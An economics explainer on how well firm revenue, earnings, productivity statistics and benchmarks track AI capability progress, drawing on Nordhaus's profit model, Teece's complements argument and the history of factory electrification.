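# Firm earnings and revenue as signals of AI capability progress, and the economic indicators that track it better

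## From what AI can do to what firms earn

Forecasters use firms' revenue and earnings, among other figures, to judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving and how much it will change the economy. Revenue is the money that customers pay a firm. Earnings, or profit, are what the firm has left after its costs. Forecasters reason that if AI systems can do more valuable work than they could last year, someone should be making more money from them.

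Earnings and revenue can understate or overstate progress in AI capability. A large technical advance can have little effect on most firms' earnings, because competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers, and the owners of things AI depends on, such as chips, may collect much of the rest. Revenue can also grow while the technology does not improve, because more people start using existing systems. Some forecasters still regard revenue as the most reliable trend available. To judge this dispute, it helps to distinguish *capability*, which is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does, from *diffusion*, which is the spread of its use across people, firms and tasks.

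### The steps in between

A new AI capability turns into profit only in stages. First, a model becomes able to do a task, and people begin to use it. Their firms then produce more, or produce the same amount for less. Prices adjust, quickly or slowly. The gain ends up with the firms' owners, staff or customers, the company that sells the AI, or that company's chip and power suppliers.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), arranges public statistics on AI in nearly this order: capabilities and costs, then investment and adoption by firms, then productivity and employment. Economists expect that sequence from a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. Investment fits the sequence awkwardly, since companies build data centres based on the sales they expect.

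The usual indicators measure different stages of the chain from AI capability to firm earnings. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test tasks, measure what models can do. Usage records and surveys measure uptake. AI suppliers' revenue also measures uptake, in money, because customers pay when they subscribe or use the product. Productivity statistics track changes in output and cost, and price indexes track changes in prices. The earnings of the firms that buy AI come last. Revenue therefore appears near the start of the chain as AI companies' sales and near the end as their customers' sales.

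### One bureau's accounts

Suppose a translation bureau handles 10,000 documents a year at $100 each. Its translators need two hours per document and earn $40 an hour, and rent and equipment cost $100,000 a year. The bureau then buys an AI subscription for $50,000 a year, which cuts the time per document to one hour. The table shows two outcomes, one where the bureau keeps its old price and one where rival bureaus have bought the same subscription and the price falls to $65. The example holds the number of documents fixed for simplicity, though a real price cut would bring extra orders.

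| | Before AI | With AI, price holds | With AI, price falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Price per document | $100 | $100 | $65 |
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $650,000 |
| Total costs | $900,000 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Earnings | $100,000 | $450,000 | $100,000 |
| Consumer surplus | $500,000 | $500,000 | $850,000 |
| Documents per hour | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
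| Output per unit of all inputs (before = 100) | 100 | 164 | 164 |

Revenue is price times quantity, but the figure a firm reports also depends on its accounting convention. If the bureau sold through an online marketplace that kept a fifth of each payment, it could book the full $1,000,000 or only the $800,000 it received. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) notes that for sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic books the whole price, while OpenAI books only its own share.

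Reports on AI companies often give a *run rate*, or annualized revenue, which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled to a full year. If the bureau bills $120,000 in a busy March, its run rate is $1,440,000, even if it bills only $1,000,000 that year. The run rate is more current than last year's total for a company that grows every month, but it is too high after an unusually good month.

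Consumer surplus is the value that customers get beyond what they pay, and it doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. If a document is worth $150 to the average customer, as assumed in the table, the 10,000 documents yield a surplus of $500,000 at a price of $100 and $850,000 at $65. The $350,000 increase equals the bureau's entire cost saving, so *pass-through*, the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices or better products, is 100%.

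Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and in the example it doubles. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, sets beside it a broader measure, *total factor productivity* (TFP), also called multifactor productivity: output per unit of all inputs combined. In its simplest form, with capital and labour as the only inputs, the Bureau calculates TFP growth as

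growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour),

where the shares are each input's part of the value of output. A rougher method will do for the bureau. At fixed prices it once needed $900,000 of inputs for its 10,000 documents and now needs $550,000, so output per unit of input has risen by 64%. The gain is smaller than the doubling in labour productivity because the rent did not halve and the subscription is a new input. Neither measure isolates technology. The Bureau lists better management and economies of scale among the other things that can raise both.

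Both productivity figures are the same in the last two columns, but earnings differ by $350,000. Statisticians would find the same productivity in both cases if they could count documents, but they more often divide revenue by a price index. If the index missed the price cut, they would record a 35% fall in output, and labour productivity would appear to rise by 30% when it had actually doubled. Soto and colleagues warn of this distortion in services, where official output is often based on revenue.

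### Where the chain can break

AI capabilities affect firms' output only when people use them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gap between potential and actual use in the US labour market. The study had language models simulate workers doing their occupations' tasks with a chatbot's help, and recorded the time saved at each step. It found that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. Yet for 79% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings, Anthropic's statistics show little use of Claude, its AI model. The savings come from a simulation and the usage figures cover one supplier, so the true gap may be much narrower. Apart from a chatbot's inherent limits, such as being unable to do physical work, the main obstacles to further savings were privacy constraints and companies'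 proprietary systems.

Paying customers also leave much of the capability unused. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI compared subscribers on the same $20-a-month plan by how much reasoning the model did for them. Subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median subscriber. The comparison holds price and access constant, but heavy reasoning does not prove that the work was valuable, and OpenAI sells AI use, so it has an interest in concluding that people use too little of it.

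Some of the unused capability is not worth buying yet. Soto and colleagues separate the cost of running the model, which is fairly easy to observe, from the fixed cost of fitting it into a firm's own systems, which outsiders cannot observe directly. A statistician could see the translation bureau's $50,000 subscription, but not the months the bureau spent rebuilding its file system and checking procedure.

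Firms can also use AI without producing more. If one certified reviewer must sign every translation, faster drafting lengthens the reviewer's queue without increasing the number of finished documents. Soto and colleagues offer such bottlenecks as one explanation for why experiments find gains on single tasks while productivity trends across sectors have hardly shifted. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, working mostly with evidence up to June 2026, described rapid growth in capabilities and in AI companies' revenue but a small effect on national productivity. They found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

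Lower costs do not necessarily lead to higher profit. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a study of whether AI is a financial bubble, argues that "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity", and that public shareholders do not necessarily capture the productivity gains. Competition pushes the translation bureau towards the table's last column, because any competitor with the same subscription can charge less than $100 and still cover its costs. Competition can also reduce the AI supplier's revenue. The supplier collects $50,000 from a customer that saves $400,000 in wages. If competing suppliers drove the subscription price down to $10,000, its revenue from the bureau would fall by 80%, even though the model was as good as before.

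### Why forecasters look beyond benchmarks

Forecasters could instead test models' capabilities directly, but tests become less informative over time. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical noise expected in that gap, then use this ratio, R, to compute an index, exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which means the gap was smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

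*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's previous model had scored 78.5%. Because models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws of the preceding three months. Astra scored 39% on it and the previous model 5.5%. The original test had understated the gap between the two models and probably overstated the ability of both.

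Developers can also train towards a test, deliberately or not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. In one of its examples, GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen the questions before.

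Saturation is not always bad news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that when every top model does well on a valid test, the models may have mastered the task. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, by members of the benchmarking team at the research group Epoch AI, also considers saturation less alarming than it seems. The second ExploitBench shows how quickly a replacement can restore the differences between models.

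However, even newer tests do not fully measure whether a model can do a job. Mathematics and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs, according to a count cited by Wan and colleagues. Newer benchmarks use paid work from many fields, and in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on them to rise with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard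 Epoch sets for employees, including the two that lead its general capability index. One small research group's standards are a narrow sample, but the result shows that a model can lead a general capability index and still fall short in a particular job.

A customer who renews an AI subscription has judged, on real work, that the results are worth the price. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, preferred revenue trends for this sort of reason, because no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work and we can't judge from how clever models seem how clever they must become. You and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, likewise treat revenue as a real-world measure of how useful AI is. Revenue can overstate that usefulness, since firms also pay for trials that come to nothing.

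### Three questions for every indicator

For each economic indicator, we can ask whether it changes when AI capability changes, whether it depends on who keeps the economic gains, and how late it arrives.

An indicator tracks capability poorly if it stays flat when models improve or moves when they don't. If a new model is better at translating contracts, the accounts of a translation bureau that handles only instruction manuals won't change. Revenue, by contrast, often moves when models haven't improved. You and Bye expect that AI revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving tomorrow, because adoption would continue to spread. They leave open whether each advance starts a new wave of adoption or whether one long wave will eventually level off. How well revenue tracks capability depends largely on the answer.

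The table shows how earnings depend on who keeps the gain. With the same model and the same hours saved, the bureau earns $450,000 or $100,000 depending on what its rivals do. Its rivals don't affect how many documents it processes per hour. Consumer surplus also depends on how the gain is split, but it moves in the opposite direction from earnings.

Some indicators take much longer than others to reflect AI progress. A benchmark score can appear on the day a model is released, while usage and revenue follow as customers sign up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labour productivity growth every quarter, at an annual rate, but the underlying gains may take far longer to show. Soto and colleagues note that measured productivity gains trailed investment by years with earlier general-purpose technologies. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* still recommends data on use and willingness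 to pay, because they are generally more meaningful than benchmarks, though slower and harder to measure.

How much each failing matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know. If the aim is to measure current capability, a lag is a serious defect and growth that comes from diffusion is noise. Forecasters predicting later impact on jobs, output or tax receipts need to account for diffusion, and a slow indicator may still be useful to them if it moves before the impact does. A security agency worried about what one skilled attacker could do with the newest model learns almost nothing from the share of firms that have bought it, but a finance ministry drawing up a ten-year budget might reasonably start with that figure.

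## Who keeps the gains when a technology improves

The translation bureau kept its whole cost saving when its rivals lacked the AI subscription, and lost all of it when they had the same one. A simpler example with only costs and prices shows why. Suppose it costs every firm in an industry $100 to make one unit of a product, including the normal return investors require. At a price of $100, the firms earn only that return. Then a new process lowers the cost to $80.

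If a single firm has the process, its rivals still lose money at any price below $100, so it can charge just under $100 and keep up to $20 on each unit. If every firm has it, a firm that charges $95 loses its customers to one that charges $90, and firms keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $80, where they earn only the normal return. Revenue per unit has then fallen by 20%. Output per unit of input has risen by 25%, because the inputs that used to make one unit now make 1.25. Pass-through is close to zero in the first case and 100% in the second, although the technology is the same.

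Many industries fall between the two for a while. Suppose several firms have the process but their factories are too small to supply the whole market. Customers still have to buy some units from firms with the old process, so the price stays at $100 and the adopters earn $20 a unit until they have built enough capacity to supply everyone. Their profit then disappears, even though the process works as well as before.

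A firm can also pass on a saving by improving its product without changing the price. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how AI companies price their services, lists lower prices, a higher margin and better quality as possible uses of the money a provider saves by reusing stored computations, with the split depending on market structure and on how visible the discount is to customers. Quality improvements at a fixed price are common in AI. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales through Microsoft's cloud platform Azure and through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models. It found that companies which keep their trained models private seldom change a model's price after launch and often release its successor at about the same price. Anthropic, for example, charged nearly the same for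 Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Customers can get a better model this way without any change in the price list or the profit margin.

### Nordhaus's model of profits that fade

The economist William Nordhaus worked out what happens between the two extremes. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, defines Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, as the profits that innovation brings on top of the normal return to investment and risk. Innovators keep a fraction α of the cost saving and customers get the rest. This fraction is the innovation's *appropriability*. If cost falls from C₀ to C₁, the new price is

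P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁).

In the example, α = 0.2 gives a price of $84 and a profit of $4 a unit. The price ranges from $80 at α = 0 to $100 at α = 1.

Such profits don't last, because patents expire, rivals copy the idea or find a way around it, and better products arrive. Nordhaus assumes that the innovator's share starts at α and shrinks at a steady rate λ, so after θ years it is αe^(−λθ). With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.08, the innovator keeps 20% of the saving at first and 9% after ten years.

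Most industries improve through a stream of innovations, and at any moment firms are still earning something from each past one. Suppose costs fall at a constant rate h. If unit cost is C today, it was Ce^(hθ) θ years ago, and it was falling then by hCe^(hθ) a year. Firms still hold the share αe^(−λθ) of that old saving. Adding up over all past years gives the profit on a unit sold today:

P − C = ∫₀^∞ αe^(−λθ) · hCe^(hθ) dθ = αhC / (λ − h).

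Dividing by C gives the steady profit margin over cost:

μ = αh / (λ − h).

Nordhaus illustrates the formula with α = 0.2, h = 0.018 and λ = 0.08, which gives 0.0036 / 0.062, or 5.8%. In a simulation with the same parameters and randomly arriving innovations, the average margin was 4.3%. Nordhaus attributes the difference to the formula's curvature. The table keeps α at 0.2 and varies h and λ.

| Yearly decay of profits (λ) | Costs fall 0.9% a year | Costs fall 1.8% a year | Costs fall 3.6% a year |
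|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.5% | 5.8% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Margins rise with the pace of innovation in every row, and doubling the pace more than doubles them. At a decay rate of 8%, going from 1.8% to 3.6% a year nearly triples the margin. So profit carries some information about technical progress even under competition. But margins fall just as clearly when imitation speeds up. A margin of 5.8% could come from an industry where costs fall by 1.8% a year and profits decay by 8%, or from one where costs fall by 4.5% a year and profits decay by 20%. Comparing one industry with itself over time is safer than comparing two industries, provided that the speed of imitation hasn't changed.

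The formula also needs λ to be larger than h. If costs fall faster than profits decay, the sum over past innovations grows without limit and the industry has no steady margin. This matters little for an economy whose productivity grows by 1 or 2% a year, but it may matter for AI. An index of quality-adjusted language-model prices in the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. If costs fell as fast as prices, h would be around 0.7, and the formula would work only if profits decayed faster than that.

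### How much American innovators kept

Nordhaus then estimated α for the US nonfarm economy from 1948 to 2001 by measuring how much capital owners' income, as a share of total costs, rose when total factor productivity grew faster. Eight versions of the estimate, some using annual data and some using ten-year averages, gave an appropriability of roughly 5–10% in an innovation's first year. Profits from innovation were 0.4–0.7% of output, and 3.8% of corporate profits over the whole period.

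The best-known result, from Nordhaus, is that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. This is lower than 5–10% because the innovator's share shrinks while society's gain continues. Nordhaus combined an initial share of 7% and a decay rate of 20% with economic growth of 3% a year and a discount rate of 10%, the rate at which a future dollar loses value compared with one today. A saving that starts at $1 a year and grows with the economy is worth 1 / (0.10 − 0.03), or about $14.30 today. The innovator's part starts at 7 cents, decays by 20% a year, and is worth 0.07 / (0.20 + 0.10 − 0.03), or about 26 cents, which is 1.8% of the total. Nordhaus does not print the exact formula behind the 2.2%, but this simple version comes close, and his own estimates run from 1.3% to 3.3%.

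The decay rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Nordhaus could not estimate it from the same data, so he assumed 20%, which fits the rate at which firms let patents lapse. Published estimates for research and development (R&D) run from 10% to 25%. In the simpler versions of the calculation, the appropriability figure equals the measured effect of productivity on margins multiplied by the assumed decay rate, so doubling the decay rate doubles the figure. The first estimate of appropriability is 3.9% at a decay rate of 10% and 15.7% at 40%. The estimated profits hardly change, because a higher initial share and a faster decay nearly cancel out.

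An attempt to follow margins from year to year failed, with some decay rates turning out negative. Nordhaus attributes this to the business cycle, which moves productivity and profits together for reasons unrelated to technology. The same problem could affect the main estimates, although the ten-year averages, which give higher figures of around 9–10%, should smooth out much of it.

Foreign innovation also makes the results less certain. American firms earn profits abroad from ideas developed at home, and foreign ideas raise American productivity while their profits go elsewhere. Nordhaus couldn't tell which effect was larger. The definition of profit also excludes the normal return on R&D spending. A company that spends a billion dollars on research and earns an ordinary return on it has no Schumpeterian profit, though its reported earnings may look healthy. The 2.2% is therefore a poor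 guide to innovative companies' total earnings.

The share of the gains that firms keep is also an average over very different industries. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and the gains go to users, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let firms keep a large part. Nordhaus adds farming, where productivity grew very fast without making farmers or equipment makers especially profitable. Software firms fall somewhere in this range, and Nordhaus thought investors in 1990s technology shares had placed them much too near the pharmaceutical end.

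With these estimates, doubling productivity growth from 1% to 2% a year raises the steady margin from about 0.4% to 0.8% of costs. A recession or a rise in energy prices can easily move profits by more than that. Profit across the whole economy is therefore a weak signal of innovation, and only a large or long-lasting change in the pace of innovation would stand out.

### What a price cut does to revenue

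Revenue responds differently, because a lower price also brings in more customers. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand. Its size, e, is roughly the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant and the price falls by a factor k (k = 2 for a halved price), customers buy k^e times as much, and revenue changes by a factor of

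k^e / k = k^(e − 1).

Suppose a supplier halves its price. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.8, customers buy 1.74 times as much and revenue falls by 13%. If e is 1.3, they buy 2.46 times as much and revenue rises by 23%. The technical advance behind the price cut could be the same in both markets. At e = 1, revenue doesn't change, however large the advance.

Small differences in the elasticity e matter when prices fall as far as they have in AI. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 over two years. A fall of that size would cut revenue to about a quarter of its earlier level if e were 0.8, and multiply it by about eight if e were 1.3. Elasticity is unlikely to stay constant over such a large price change, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive revenue is to it.

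The same study estimated elasticities from daily usage on OpenRouter. Companies there charge by the token, a short piece of text, and several often sell the same freely available model at different prices. Comparing all models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55, but that figure is biased because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing sellers of the same model gave 1.08, and a stricter version gave 1.11, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. These figures mostly measure customers moving between sellers, and some of that movement happens because OpenRouter's software automatically sends requests to cheaper sellers. Customers gain nothing by switching when all sellers cut prices together, so elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also describes overall demand as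 inelastic, with hobbyists sensitive to price and businesses willing to pay more for a model they trust.

Going by these short-run estimates, falling prices alone should have shrunk the AI industry's revenue, yet usage on OpenRouter has grown enormously. Demirer and colleagues suggest that firms need time to decide whether and how to use AI, so demand may respond much more over years than over days. The formula also assumes that the product stays the same. When a model can do something new, customers want more of it at every price, which raises revenue in a way that elasticity doesn't capture.

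### Owners of what the technology needs

The gains from a technology can go to innovators or customers, but they can also go to whoever owns something the technology can't do without. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revision of a 1986 paper, Teece explains why companies that invent important products often make little money from them. Their profits depend partly on how easy the invention is to copy. The formula for Coca-Cola syrup is easy to protect, but the simplex algorithm, a method for solving optimisation problems, is almost impossible to. Profits also depend on *complements*, the things a firm needs to bring the invention to market, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service.

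Some complements are generic. A maker of running shoes can use ordinary manufacturing equipment, which many suppliers offer, so none can charge much extra. Other complements are specialised to the invention. If the invention is easy to copy, several firms will want the same specialised complement, and its owner can make them bid against each other. Teece concludes that established firms with an airtight monopoly over specialised complements could end up with all the profit from an easily copied invention.

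In the example of the $100 product, every firm knows the $80 process, but it needs a special chip, and the chip maker can supply only enough for half the market. Customers still need units from the old process, so the price stays at $100. Firms bid up the price of the chips until it adds $20 to the cost of each unit made with the new process, because until then that process is still cheaper. Firms earn the normal return and customers pay the old price, so the chip maker gets all of the gain, even if its chips have not improved.

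The medical scanner is Teece's main historical case. In 1973 the British company EMI introduced the computerised axial tomography (CAT) scanner in the United States. It was the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide but General Electric and Technicare could, and these competitors were able to copy the machine's essential features. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and losses on the scanner drove EMI into a takeover. IBM's personal computer, by contrast, used no particularly advanced technology and was a huge success. Anyone judging technical progress by the two companies' profits would have wrongly ranked the personal computer above the scanner.

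Inventors have a harder time keeping the gains from general-purpose technologies. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, argues that the pioneers of these technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. No single company owns the complements in every industry that could use the technology, so the inventor has to license or sell to others. The more widely useful the technology is, the weaker the inventor's bargaining position, because it can't credibly threaten to do everything itself. Pilkington, a British glassmaker, developed a process for making flat glass that had cut production costs by about 75% by 1974. It had strong patents but licensed the process around the world for 6% of revenue. If competition pushes the price down to cost, a sheet that once cost $100 to make and now costs $25 earns Pilkington a royalty of about $1.60,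 or roughly 2% of the saving.

Teece adds that the scarce complement can change over time. This makes it hard to follow a technology through one company's earnings. If a shortage of chips gives way to a shortage of electricity, profits will move from chip makers to power companies, and that shift will be weak evidence of how capable AI has become.

### When profits would follow capability

Profits track capability more closely when suppliers keep more of the gains, which in Nordhaus's model means a higher α or a lower λ. Having few suppliers helps, but profit then depends more on the leader's advantage over its rivals than on the level of the technology. Suppose one firm can make a product for $80 and its only rival for $90. The leader charges just under $90 and earns about $10 a unit. If both then cut their costs by $20, the leader charges just under $70 and still earns about $10. A leading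 AI company could likewise earn the same profit year after year while every company's models improved quickly.

Profits track the value of a technology to its users more closely when capacity is scarce. If suppliers can't serve everyone, the price rises to what the last customer they can serve is willing to pay. When a new model does more for that customer, the price and profits go up, even if suppliers compete. The link weakens when suppliers build more capacity, since prices and profits can fall sharply while the models stay as good as before.

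Lock-in, where customers find it hard to change supplier, also lets a company charge for improvements that its rivals have matched, and go on charging after it has stopped improving. High profits in such a market may reflect the difficulty of switching more than the quality of the product. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* predicts that AI profits will come increasingly from lock-in as token prices fall. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to other software, makes switching easier in principle. But the applications that use it still handle model choice and logins in their own ways, so switching can become harder even as tokens get cheaper.

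### Will AI supply be concentrated?

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, see concentration at every level of the AI industry. Nvidia dominates advanced chips, a few companies supply the leading models, and established firms control much of the data, the business software and the mobile operating systems through which AI reaches its users. Their economic model treats AI as an input that a country buys from a single foreign supplier, which charges an access fee and a fee for each use. The supplier typically raises its fees until AI is barely worth adopting, and if a regulator caps one fee, it raises the other. As a result, consumer prices don't fall as much as the labour savings from AI would allow.

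A monopoly supplier could raise the translation bureau's subscription from $50,000 to nearly all of the $400,000 it saves in wages. The bureau's earnings would return to about $100,000, and the supplier's revenue would be a good measure of how much labour the software saved. But that revenue would depend on wages as well as capability. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, widespread adoption pushes down the wages of the workers it displaces, which makes the old way of working cheaper and limits what the supplier can charge. If translators' pay fell from $40 to $30 an hour, the 10,000 hours saved would be worth only $300,000, and the supplier would have to cut its price even though its software was no worse.

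Athey and Scott Morton describe their models as deliberately stylised, and accept that freely available models, new entrants and fast followers might keep a dominant supplier in check. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) are less hopeful in *Old Moats for New Models*. They apply Teece's two questions to generative AI, asking whether the knowledge needed to build and run models leaks out of companies, and who controls the specialised infrastructure. According to a summary from MIT Sloan, they think dominant firms will probably keep control of critical infrastructure. They expect a market with a few large firms, unless governments help others share that infrastructure or a technology giant backs open models to hurt its rivals.

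The evidence on models themselves suggests more competition. By the OECD's count, the number of developers whose models offer the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over about three years. Few models remain the best at their price for more than a few months. On OpenRouter, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025, and Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models of December 2025 had existed in February. Such quick turnover suggests that λ is high and that a model's advantage earns money only briefly.

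However, the same data contain signs of market power. Freely available models cost about 90% less than private ones with similar benchmark scores, but accounted for only about a quarter of tokens at the end of 2025. Customers must see a difference that the benchmarks miss, or trust the better-known brands. Within most uses, such as programming or marketing, sales were as concentrated as with two or three equal-sized suppliers. More than half of the firms buying models through Azure used only one model in a given month, but Azure then sold mainly OpenAI's models, so this is weak evidence of loyalty to a particular company. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so the wider market may be less competitive than OpenRouter's figures suggest.

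The markets for chips and cloud computing are more concentrated than the market for models. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and that three companies together had 74% of the cloud market. It also lists chips among the inputs whose supply is slow to rise when prices do. By Teece's reasoning, if models remain easy to replace and chips stay scarce, chip makers will keep more of the gains than the companies that train models.

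Smith (2025), an economics writer, argues in *Who will actually profit from the AI boom?* that competition will hold profits down. Smith notes that in August 2025 the share prices of the large public AI companies were only somewhat high compared with their earnings. Investors who expected enormous profits from AI would have paid far more. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic together were worth less than $1 trillion, against about $4.5 trillion for Nvidia. Smith thinks investors expect AI companies to lose most of the value they create to competition. But investors would also have paid modest prices if they doubted that AI would become very capable, or if they expected it to but thought the profits were too far off to be worth much. We can't tell from share prices alone which of these beliefs investors held.

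## Electricity in factories: a long lag and gains that went elsewhere

Factory electrification is a good test of whether competition and scarce complements can keep a major technical advance from showing up in firms' accounts, because it is long finished and well documented. The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Computers had not yet visibly raised productivity, a puzzle economists call the Solow paradox, and David pointed out that electricity had also taken decades to do so. Much of the engineering history comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), which traces American manufacturers' shift from steam engines to electric motors between 1880 and 1930.

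### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most late nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned line shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work had to travel back and forth across the floor.

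Factories began to use electric motors around 1883, and the first ones usually replaced only the steam engine. In textile mills, one large motor might drive well over a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts. The mill could now use power from a distant river, but its layout stayed the same. Factories that needed a lot of power often had no reason to switch, because a large steam engine was still cheaper to run.

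In the 1890s manufacturers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. One department could work overtime without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but Devine found that energy made up only about 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs.

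The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could carry materials overhead. A faulty motor stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often found that output rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Firms with good results were probably keener to report them, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

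Unit drive spread slowly, partly because toolmakers had to redesign their machines and because individual motors for a group of machines needed five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute most of the delay to existing factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them was unprofitable.

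In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) found signs of the same difference in North Carolina records from 1905 to 1926. Cotton mills that ran entirely on electricity had a much larger productivity advantage over non-electric mills than mills that combined electricity with steam or water power did. The records don't describe the mills' layouts, so full electrification is only a rough stand-in for reorganisation.

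### How long the gains took

The table combines Devine's figures for power and productivity in American manufacturing. Motor capacity is the electric share multiplied by total capacity, except for 1889, where Devine gives the figure directly.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Motor capacity (million horsepower) | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Rise in output per hour over ten years | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
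|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 0.015 | 127 | 27% | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | under 0.5 | 146 | 15% | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 | 167 | 14% | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 | 187 | 12% | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.7 | 322 | 72% | 75 |

Total factor productivity growth in manufacturing rose even more sharply. David and Wright put it at 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929.

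Electricity became cheaper only gradually. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that its price relative to other consumer prices fell by a factor of ten between 1903 and 2000, an average of a little over 2% a year. The fall was uneven, and David and Wright identify a substantial drop after 1914–17 in the real rates that utilities charged.

The length of the lag depends on where we start counting. The productivity surge began about 36 years after the first factory motors, about 20 years after Crocker's report of large gains, and ten years after motors accounted for a quarter of factory power, but only two to five years after the drop in utility rates. These dates are approximate, since most of the figures are ten years apart and 1919 was an unusual year just after a war.

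Some places gained quickly despite the national lag. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared industries that used a lot of energy with those that used little, in counties near and far from early hydroelectric plants. Near the plants, productivity in the energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. By 1920 their lead over the other industries had grown by about 10% more than it had elsewhere. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag. Electricity may therefore have been slow to raise national productivity mainly because few factories could get cheap power, and less because managers needed decades to learn how to use it.

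### What company accounts would have suggested

An investor in 1900 would have seen little sign of the coming transformation. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. Over the following decade, 60–70% of motor capacity ran on electricity that manufacturers generated themselves, so power companies' revenue excluded most factory use. Factories with group drive had cut their coal bills, but this barely affected their total costs. Engineers' meetings were a better source of evidence. At one in 1901, Crocker described the much larger gains from unit drive.

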